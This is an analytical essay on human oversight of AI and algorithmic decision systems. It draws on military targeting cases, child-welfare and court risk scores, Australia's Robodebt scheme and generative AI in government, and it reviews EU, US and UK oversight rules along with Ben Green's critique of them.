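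Officials reportedly defended the decision by saying that targeting in the Iran campaign, even including Minab, was better than it would have been without Maven. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in deaths does not by itself show that accuracy got worse, because a faster system allows more strikes. To settle the matter, the Pentagon would have to publish how often strikes hit the wrong target with and without Maven, comparing similar kinds of targets.

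The pace of strikes matters even if accuracy is unchanged. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, or about 400 a day after the first day. If one target in 100 were wrong, 1,000 strikes would include ten mistakes and 13,000 would include 130. If a proper check took one analyst an hour, checking 400 targets a day would require 50 analysts working eight-hour days. A commander who sets that pace without providing enough analysts has in effect decided to leave some targets unchecked.

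Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the military mainly uses these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Training operators to judge individual outputs better does not correct that confusion among leaders.

### The Chinese ship, 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Unlike Maven's users, who knew they were using AI, the forces that prepared to board the ship did not know that a chatbot had supplied this conclusion. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the incident for CNN in September, citing anonymous sources, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

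Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the sequence. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

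Commanders treated the report as accurate. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered the chatbot's part in it, and halted the operation. (The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* attributes the discovery to an analyst.) One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

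The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* points out that this report was formatted like any other. Readers of intelligence reports normally assume that a trained analyst has weighed the sources, and the familiar format gave them no reason to think otherwise, whereas a raw chatbot answer might have made them suspicious.

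The commanders trusted a colleague's report, so this was not automation bias in the usual sense. A course on chatbot errors would have taught them what to look for in AI output, but they had no reason to think they were reading any. Training could have made a real difference for the analyst, who was the last person able to judge the answer knowing it came from a chatbot. The analyst could have compared the conclusion with the manifest or asked a specialist whether the listed goods had any use in a nuclear weapon.

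Commanders could still have asked for the evidence earlier. Very few cargo ships carry parts for nuclear weapons, so a report of one that does needs much stronger support than a report of one carrying machine tools. It would have been sensible to ask for the original manifest before sending up aircraft, whoever wrote the report. A closer look at the intelligence eventually stopped the operation.

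Requiring reports to disclose AI use would help only if the disclosure is specific. Readers will soon ignore the line "prepared with AI" if most reports carry it. They need to know whether software arranged the headings or identified the cargo, and which original documents a person has read. The Pentagon's principles already require military AI to be traceable, but Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying information from AI. CNN's sources also said that comparable mistakes had happened before, so better training for this one analyst would not have solved the problem.

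### Lavender and the errors commanders accept

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on an Israeli system called Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and one described his role as little more than a stamp of approval.

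The Israeli military rejected this account. It denied using AI to identify militants, described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The two sides therefore disagree about both what the officers were supposed to do and how well they did it.

The 20-second approvals could reflect automation bias, as many readers concluded, or a decision by commanders to accept a certain level of error. The officers said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time, and then approved its wide use. If so, an officer who approved a wrong name may have known that about one name in ten was wrong and approved it because that was the policy.

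If 10% of 37,000 names were wrong, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake, though the sample gives only a rough estimate and the army did not attack everyone on the list. Some of the reported mistakes had a recognisable pattern, such as the system marking someone who had been given a militant's old phone or who shared a militant's name. Training could teach officers to look for such cases, much as benefits officers can learn to look for claimants with two jobs.

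The officer would also have needed time and permission to act on what he found. Checking 100 names takes about half an hour at 20 seconds each, but nearly 17 hours at ten minutes each. An officer who insisted on ten minutes would have departed from the pace his commanders had set, and he would have needed their support to continue.

The second reading seems more likely if the officers' account is accurate, although automation bias may have made the policy easier to follow. That reading also fits the algorithm aversion that *Black Box Warfare* found among Israeli military personnel, because people who hesitate to rely on an algorithm in an experiment may still approve a name in 20 seconds when their orders call for it. If commanders had wanted fewer mistakes, they could have required a higher score before Lavender marked anyone, or assigned more officers to check each name.

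## Caseworkers, judges and other public officials

Civilian officials usually have more time to decide than a missile crew. A judge can adjourn a bail hearing, and a child-protection worker can call the school before she decides whether to visit a family. These officials also handle hundreds of similar cases a year, which gives researchers far more decisions to study than a handful of shootdowns does.

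But officials get little feedback, and most of it concerns one kind of mistake. A judge may hear within weeks that a defendant she released has missed his court date, but she never finds out whether someone she jailed would have turned up. Citizens can appeal, but appeals are as one-sided here as in the benefits office, since a small child can't complain when an agency wrongly closes her case.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

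Selective adherence is following advice when it fits one's existing beliefs about a group of people, and discounting it when it doesn't. The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants judged school teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

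In the first experiment, 605 members of the public deferred to the algorithm no more than to the expert. The second, with 904 people, had the same result. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teachers' ethnic background in the second experiment. People followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

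The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They did not defer to the algorithm either, but unlike the citizens in the earlier experiment, they showed no selective adherence. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, many of them from minorities. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. Civil servants may also differ from the public in other ways, or the earlier result may have been a fluke.

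A related experiment, *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023), found that Dutch police officers were more likely to trust and follow AI advice when it matched their own intuition, and that explanations made no difference. The study gave 124 officers descriptions of a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended where to block them. Favouring advice they agreed with is not necessarily a bias, since an experienced officer may know better than the system. But a system bought to correct officers' mistakes won't do so if they follow it only when they already agree.

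Staff may also fail to reject discriminatory advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and found that they followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one. The participants were not public officials, but hiring and lending resemble many decisions that officials make. An agency could check its own records for this problem by comparing how often staff accept the same recommendation for people from different groups.

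### Screeners who overrode wrong scores

When someone calls the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a worker decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to give each call a score from 1 to 20. The score estimates how likely the child is to be the subject of another call or to end up in care. If the estimated risk of care is high enough, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss it.

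The county later discovered that a technical fault had been feeding the tool wrong data, such as zeros in place of a family's history, so some workers had seen scores that were too high or too low. Nobody could ethically plant such errors in real child-abuse cases, so the fault gave researchers a rare chance to study their effects. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with those they should have seen, using data on 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced.

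Workers used the tool. They investigated 71% of the calls that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58% before, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. But they did not always follow it. They investigated 66% of all the calls it labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake.

Workers did better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. The investigations support these choices, as the county went on to provide services in more than half of the underestimated cases and in only 15% of the others.

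This is some of the best field evidence that officials can catch a system's errors, but more than half of the calls mistakenly labeled mandatory still led to an investigation. Below the highest scores, workers showed little sign of noticing that a score was too high. The corrected score is also only a prediction, so a worker who departed from it was not necessarily wrong.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still open the underlying records, which were correct even when the score was wrong. If the records had been out of date, as at Minab, reading them would not have exposed the error. The workers had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. People hired later might not have that skill, which is an argument for teaching new staff to read the records and decide without a score before they receive one.

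Elsewhere, caseworkers may pay scores much less attention. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* analyses transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. They noticed very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their decision, they rarely changed the decision. Instead, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to old data and lacked context. This is sometimes true, for example when a caseworker has visited the home in the last week. But caseworkers could say the same about any score, so the explanation doesn't help them recognise when a score is right.

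### Judges who depart from risk scores

Many American courts give judges a score for the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Most of these tools are AI only in a loose sense. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) explains that most use older statistical methods rather than machine learning. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), for example, adds up points for nine factors.

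The scores are informative but far from certain. In studies of six pretrial tools, defendants who went on to miss court or reoffend scored higher than those who did not in 64% to 73% of pairs, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A judge who knows something relevant about a case therefore has plenty of room to improve on the score.

Virginia judges receive risk scores when they sentence people for serious crimes. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but also departed systematically from the recommendations. The defendant's age, marriage and employment predicted departures towards leniency, while black defendants tended to receive longer sentences than the recommendations implied. There was no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment.

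These departures have different explanations. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so their age raises their risk scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a lighter sentence may accept his risk score and still think he deserves another chance. Race provides no such justification, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that bias against an out-group may explain the longer sentences.

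Uneven use of scores can also widen the gap between groups. A 2019 study by Alex Albright, summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that the racial gap in detention grew after Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail decisions. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. Judges also overrode scores of low or moderate risk more often for black defendants than for white ones. Checking only whether the scores were fair would not have revealed either pattern.

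The first randomised trial in a court covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received PSA recommendations followed them 70% of the time, and their rates of wrongly lenient and wrongly harsh decisions did not differ significantly from those of judges without the recommendations. A trial of this size could easily miss a change of three or four percentage points, but it does rule out a very large one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also found no sign in the field studies that judges relied on scores too much. In Virginia, the scores' influence faded over time.

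### Telling a good override from a bad one

When a judge jails a defendant whom a tool recommended releasing, nobody can find out whether he would have come back to court. Courts can observe that only for defendants who are released, including those the tool recommended jailing. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Because a person in jail cannot miss court, a simple count of known mistakes would make overrides that jail defendants look perfect.

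One solution is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. Stevenson and Doleac used this assumption to simulate what would have happened if Virginia's judges had always followed the recommendation to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. The assumption is weak if judges notice real danger signs that the score leaves out, because the people they jail are then riskier than their scores suggest.

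A better method relies on courts that assign cases to judges at random. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 108 miss court, and the strict judge releases 700, of whom 56 miss court. Researchers know which of the lenient judge's 900 missed court, so they can test which 200 of them an algorithm would have jailed to match the strict judge's rate. If 80 of those 200 missed court, following the algorithm would have left 28 missed appearances, half the strict judge's total, with the same number of people in jail.

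Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose study Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, applied this idea to bail decisions. Their algorithm could have cut crime, which they measured mainly as failure to appear, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Strict judges jailed extra people at every level of risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest defendants. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions also did better than the judges, presumably because it applied their usual reasoning without their day-to-day inconsistency.

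The method has a gap because even the most lenient judge jails some defendants, and researchers can only make assumptions about them. The method also requires an algorithm designed for the same goal as the judge's. The judges in this study could legally consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, which makes the comparison fairer than it would be for sentencing.

Angelova and colleagues used a similar approach to evaluate judges' overrides. They estimated that about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and about 10% did better. To find out why, they collected details from the case reports. The better judges were less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, a weak predictor of misconduct. These explanations are tentative because the study covered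 only 62 judges, but they suggest that a court could teach judges which facts have justified overrides in its own past cases and which have not.

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by choosing an outcome they can observe whatever the official decides. For example, hospitals record a child's injuries whether or not anyone investigated the family. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which child-protection workers were given an algorithm's risk predictions while they decided which cases to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. The workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk, but did not follow the algorithm mechanically. The trial shows that giving workers the predictions worked overall, but it can't show whether each override was right. In Grimon and Mills's simulations, combining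 workers and the algorithm did better than automating the decision.

That result is much more encouraging than the trial with judges. The child-protection workers were dividing up a limited number of investigations, so a better ranking was directly useful to them. Judges also have to weigh liberty, punishment and public reaction, and they can't work out from a risk score how much each should count.

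### Robodebt

Good judgement is of little use to officials who have no power to act on it. Mainly between 2016 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency used a scheme called Robodebt to recover benefits that it believed it had overpaid. Robodebt was simple automation without machine learning. A computer spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits.

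Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. His earnings average A$1,000 a fortnight over the whole year, so the computer would treat him as having failed to report A$1,000 in every fortnight of his claim. Anyone who looked at his payslips would see the mistake.

Compliance officers used to investigate such mismatches and could ask employers for records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to do that work themselves by finding payslips that were often years old. If they couldn't, the agency relied on the average. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, recognised the errors and warned senior officials in 2017, but the scheme continued for two more years. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was probably unlawful without new legislation, but most staff had no way of knowing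 that.

Appeals did not stop the scheme either. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The agency did not challenge these rulings, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt did not hear of them. In 2021 a federal court judge approved a settlement and put the unlawful debts at at least A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt had been "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

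Taylor had already found the error, so a course on automation bias would have done little for her. She needed the authority to stop a debt letter, and her managers needed a rule requiring them to investigate when an officer reported the same fault in several files.

### Generative AI in government offices

Risk scores and Robodebt each produced a single number. Civil servants now also use language models to summarise reports, draft letters and analyse data. An error may be one sentence in a page of otherwise accurate text. In late 2024 the UK government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, but this was their own estimate, and it does not show how many errors they missed.

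The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own 1,000-licence pilot of the same software and found no robust evidence that time savings had made the department more productive. In a small set of observed tasks, Copilot users summarised reports faster and better than colleagues without it, but they analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. A manager who heard only the 26-minute figure might have encouraged staff to use Copilot for both tasks.

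A more rigorous experiment at Ireland's central bank found a similar split. For *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context*, Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025) recruited 143 staff. Each chose either to answer questions about insurers' reports or to analyse a large insurance dataset. The researchers randomly gave some of them a tool based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Graders did not know who had used it.

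| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about reports, average quality score | 1.89 | 2.21 |
| Questions about reports, average time | 50 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Data analysis, average score out of 40 | 36.5 | 32.3 |

Staff who used AI on the reports did well when the answer was in one section and worse when they had to gather information from the whole document. An official who asks such a tool to list every risk an insurer mentions therefore needs to search the report herself for risks the tool missed.

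In the data task, staff without AI had a spreadsheet with pivot tables, a standard feature that adds up and sorts figures reliably. They were right more often than staff with AI and took about as long. Newer models are far better at data analysis, so the 12% drop in quality may no longer apply. But the comparison is worth repeating with each new model, because an agency could easily replace a dependable tool with a more impressive one that makes more mistakes.

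Fitzpatrick and colleagues found that weaker performers gained most on the reports. Staff who had scored in the bottom half on an earlier test without AI went from 1.38 to 2.12 when they used it. Some of that gain would probably have happened anyway, since people who do badly on one test tend to do better on the next. Weaker performers are also the least able to spot a wrong answer, so an office that gives them AI should also give them more help checking its answers.

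Child welfare is a harder test, because experts may disagree about the right answer. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian agency that was worried about keeping some families under supervision for too long. They had a language model mark which of 6,031 notes from 100 closed cases showed work towards the goals in the family's plan. One researcher labelled the same notes by hand and took doubtful ones to two colleagues from the agency.

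The model and the researcher agreed on 80% of the notes in cases that lasted up to 145 days, and on 73% in cases of 233 to 387 days. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, fell from 0.60 to 0.40 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). In the longer cases, the model also marked as relevant 47% of the notes that the researcher considered irrelevant. A supervisor who relied on the model would have thought that families were getting more of the planned help than they were.

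Many of the errors followed patterns that staff could learn. If a plan mentioned "support", the model tended to count notes about any kind of support. It also missed some relevant notes because it did not recognise a hospital's initials or the name of a mental-health form. The model was a small version of Llama 3.1, which the researchers ran on their own computers to keep the families' records private. A stronger model would probably avoid many of these mistakes, and telling this one what the initials meant might also have helped.

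Other disagreements had no clear answer. One plan said the agency would help separated parents work with a family mediator, but the caseworker ended up mediating herself, although this was not her job. Moon and colleagues report that frontline workers might count this as progress on the plan, while managers might not.

In the longest cases, notes about the plan became less common over time, often because the family had a new problem. A parent under house arrest, for example, might be unable to make the visits the plan required. A system that measured progress against the old plan could make the caseworker appear to have neglected the family when she was dealing with something more urgent. Her supervisor would have to read the recent notes to learn this, and then update the plan before using the software again.

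## Rules that require trained users and a power to override

Colleen Taylor could see what was wrong with Robodebt but had no power to stop it. Several laws and policies are now meant to give people in her position both the training to judge an AI system and the authority to overrule it. They include the European Union's AI Act, which is law, a White House memorandum that binds US federal agencies, and the American and British defence ministries' rules for their own staff. The international texts on military AI are not binding so far.

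### The EU AI Act

The Act places duties on providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, which use them in their work. A welfare agency that buys software to assess claims is a deployer.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act, on AI literacy, covers staff and contractors who use any AI system, from ordinary chatbots to risk scores. It took effect in February 2025, but the EU has since weakened it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows both versions. Organisations originally had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Now they must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Both versions require them to consider what their staff already know, where they will use the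 system, and whom it will affect.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the literacy duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. Parliament voted by 569 to 45 for amendments that kept literacy measures compulsory, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is a compromise. According to its preamble, a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

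An agency could probably comply with the new Article 4 by giving staff a short online course, even if they got no better at spotting errors. The old version was only a little stricter, because it didn't define a sufficient level of AI literacy or require a test. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. An official could have all of that and still accept a wrong summary, as many doctors did after 20 hours of training.

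Articles 14 and 26 are more demanding but apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include many systems that help decide who gets public benefits, and many that police, border authorities and courts use. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can do five things. Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, reproduces the wording of the first four:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
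- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output

The fifth is to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that halts it safely, as the text on activeMind.legal shows. A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities.

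The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an agency that deploys an AI system to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. The agency must also monitor the system and suspend it if there is reason to think that using it poses a risk.

Together the two articles would give the benefits officer a system she can override and the authority to do so. But they don't specify how competent she must be or how much time she should have for each claim. A court might decide that "support" includes enough time, but an agency could argue that a help desk is sufficient. Article 14 also requires providers to help users stay aware of over-reliance, but it doesn't address the opposite error of rejecting correct advice.

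The Act exempts software from these duties if it only does preparatory work for a decision, poses no significant risk and does not profile people. The supplier of a tool that summarises benefit claims could argue that the tool is exempt, even though an officer who trusts a wrong summary may refuse a valid claim.

The 2026 changes postponed these duties but did not alter their wording. The changes took effect on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

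| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Since 2 February 2025, with the weaker wording since July 2026 |
| Oversight (Articles 14 and 26) of high-risk systems in listed uses such as benefits, policing and justice | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| Oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |
| Oversight of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

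The last row gives agencies an incentive to buy early. An agency that installs risk-scoring software in November 2027 can use it for more than two and a half years before the oversight duties apply, as long as nobody significantly changes its design. Until then, Article 4 may be the only one of the three articles that protects the people the software scores.

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European army that uses such a system to choose targets has no duties under these articles.

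### US federal agencies

The United States has no equivalent law for its federal agencies, but the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies are run, sets rules for their use of AI. Memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, is mainly about speeding up adoption, but also lists minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

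Agencies must assess the likely effects of such a system, test it before use and monitor it afterwards. Its operators must have enough training to interpret and act on its output and manage the risks. Agencies must also provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits the harm if something goes wrong. People affected by a decision should have access to human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate.

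The phrase "principal basis" makes the rule depend on how staff use the tool. The summary is arguably not a principal basis for the benefits officer's decision if she reads the whole file and uses the summary only to find her way around, but it is if she signs the refusal because of the summary. An agency therefore can't classify the tool correctly without knowing how much its staff rely on it, and few agencies measure that. Under the memorandum, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the rules just by adding a reviewer.

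Agencies had a year to comply, until April 2026, and were supposed to stop using high-impact systems that didn't. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice, for example if following it would seriously impede critical work. The rules also don't cover national security systems.

A second memorandum, M-26-04, issued in December 2025, covers purchases of language models. It is mainly about political neutrality, but it also requires agencies to ask suppliers for documentation about the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. These could help staff learn where a model fails if someone turns the documentation into training.

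### Rules for armed forces

The main American rule for weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot.

Under the directive, operators and commanders need training in how a weapon's autonomous functions work and what they can and cannot do under realistic conditions. The controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand, show what the system is doing, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or request input from the operator. The Patriot battery that shot down the F-18 in 2003 would have failed a serious test of these requirements,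 since the tactical director did not realise that readying a launcher would fire it.

Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some defensive systems that an operator supervises are exempt, probably including air defences such as Patriot when they protect a base from missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

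The directive is about weapons, so it does not clearly cover software such as Maven, which helps people choose targets but does not fire at them. It certainly doesn't cover an analyst who uses a chatbot to write an intelligence report. In 2026, both kinds of software were involved in the military's most serious known AI incidents.

In May 2026, Kahn and colleagues still cited the 2023 directive as an example of national policy on human oversight. Because the directive is department policy rather than law, a defense secretary could change it without a vote in Congress, although the department would have to notify Congress within 30 days.

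The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a 2023 American initiative, is broader because it covers military AI in general. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. According to the text that Kahn and colleagues quote, states should train anyone who uses military AI, or approves its use, to understand what it can and cannot do, so that they can make judgements that suit the situation and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Training those who approve its use matters because a commander who has never seen the software may be the only person with the authority to refuse it. But the declaration is not legally binding, and it would not have helped commanders who didn't know AI was involved, as in the case of the Chinese ship.

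Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for 13 years. Under a provisional text from May 2025, states are to take measures "to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start drafting rules. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to produce a text, but that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a slower path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has resisted binding rules.

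Britain's Ministry of Defence published its own directive, JSP 936, in November 2024. It covers AI across the ministry's work, not just in weapons, and puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One requires that the relevant people appropriately understand an AI system and its outputs, and that designers build in ways to help them. Another requires the ministry to clearly establish who is responsible for a system and how people will control it throughout its life. Each major part of the ministry has a senior officer who is accountable for its responsible use of AI. A worried operator can report to that officer, but this doesn't by itself give the operator the power to stop a system.

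Both international texts name automation bias, but neither passage mentions algorithm aversion. That is understandable, since wrongly firing on someone is usually worse than wrongly holding back. But an army that complied by making its soldiers more sceptical could do harm if they already rejected too much advice, as the Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* did. The declaration's requirement that people understand a system's capabilities as well as its limitations is a better guide, because knowing both gives them reasons to accept advice as well as to reject it.

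### The Pentagon's adoption drive

In January 2026 the Pentagon published an AI strategy that called for adoption at "wartime speed". ARI interprets this as a judgement that adopting AI slowly is worse than adopting it before questions of safety, reliability and oversight are fully settled. The strategy also aims to give staff the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release.

That target makes training harder, because an update can change where a system makes errors, as in Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game. An organisation that replaces its models within 30 days of each release has less than a month to find out where the new one fails and tell the people who use it. A general course would not solve this, because it can't describe the faults of a model newer than the course.

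Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the portal, GenAI.mil, added two more companies' models on 31 August. In December, about a year after the portal opened, Graham (2026) reported in *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* that a training board for defence intelligence was still working on what a senior official called "very basic" requirements.

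The department did offer free classes when the portal opened, and West Point teaches its cadets about AI. In November a senior official described AI as a "fundamental requirement" in training for cybersecurity staff (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training*). But without a common baseline for training, a commander can't assume that an analyst who arrives from another unit has learned even to check a chatbot's sources.

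The Pentagon also has few people to enforce its own principles. In 2022 it chose an office to oversee the responsible use of AI. By February 2026 the office had filled only three of its ten authorised positions, according to a Government Accountability Office report covered in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Even a full staff of ten would be very small for so large a department.

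### Green's objection to oversight rules

Organisations might not carry out the rules, and Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks the rules themselves are flawed. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world and found that they took three approaches.

Some rules restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. An agency can get around such a rule by having a person click "approve" at the end. Others require that officials be free to override the algorithm, but this does not ensure that they override it well. A third group requires oversight to be "meaningful", for example by making sure that officials understand the system. Green argues that there is little evidence that the usual methods, such as explanations and training, achieve this. The EU's Articles 14 and 26 belong mostly to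 the second and third groups.

More seriously, he concludes from this that oversight rules can make a bad system easier to adopt. Suppose a city wants to buy software that predicts which families will harm their children, and critics object that it is often wrong. The city replies that a trained caseworker will make every final decision. Reassured, the council approves the purchase. The caseworkers then miss many of the errors, as people in experiments often do. When a child is hurt, the public blames the caseworker who followed the score, while the officials who bought the software and the company that sold it can point out that a human was in charge.

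The Army board that wanted to reprimand the tactical director after the F-18 shootdown did something similar. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a practitioner who has also noticed the false reassurance and complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI.

Green's claim that people can't oversee these systems is too sweeping. It fits the people who judged used-car prices, whose overrides were mostly mistakes. It fits Allegheny County's screeners less well, since they could consult the correct records and caught many wrong scores. People seem to oversee a system best when they have skills or information of their own, so it's a mistake to write rules as if people could always do this or never could.

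His argument about legitimacy still holds despite this objection, because it assumes only that agencies promise oversight without checking whether it works. None of the rules above clearly requires an agency to find out how many errors its reviewers catch.

Removing people would not fix a flawed system either. Robodebt did more harm because compliance officers no longer investigated each mismatch. But the case also supports Green's argument, because the 2014 legal advice should have stopped the scheme before any compliance officer had to object.

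Green would therefore move the main check to an earlier stage. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public, or its elected representatives, would then have to approve the justification. This would suit a welfare department better than an army, which can't publish how its targeting software works. A committee of legislators could review the software in secret, though. Such reviews can also become a formality if the reviewers don't understand the evidence.

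### Testing oversight before relying on it

The most practical part of Green's proposal is to test oversight before relying on it as a safeguard. Suppose a benefits agency gives its officers 1,000 old claims with known answers, and the software gets 50 of them wrong. If the officers correct 20 of those errors but also overrule the software on 30 claims it got right, the agency makes 60 mistakes instead of 50. It would satisfy a rule requiring trained staff with the power to override, even though those staff make its decisions worse. If they correct 35 errors and introduce only ten, the total falls to 25, and the agency has good evidence to show a court or legislature that its oversight works.

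The test should use the officers' normal workload. If they have an hour for each claim in the test but 12 minutes at work, the result will be far too optimistic. The agency should also repeat the test after each major update.

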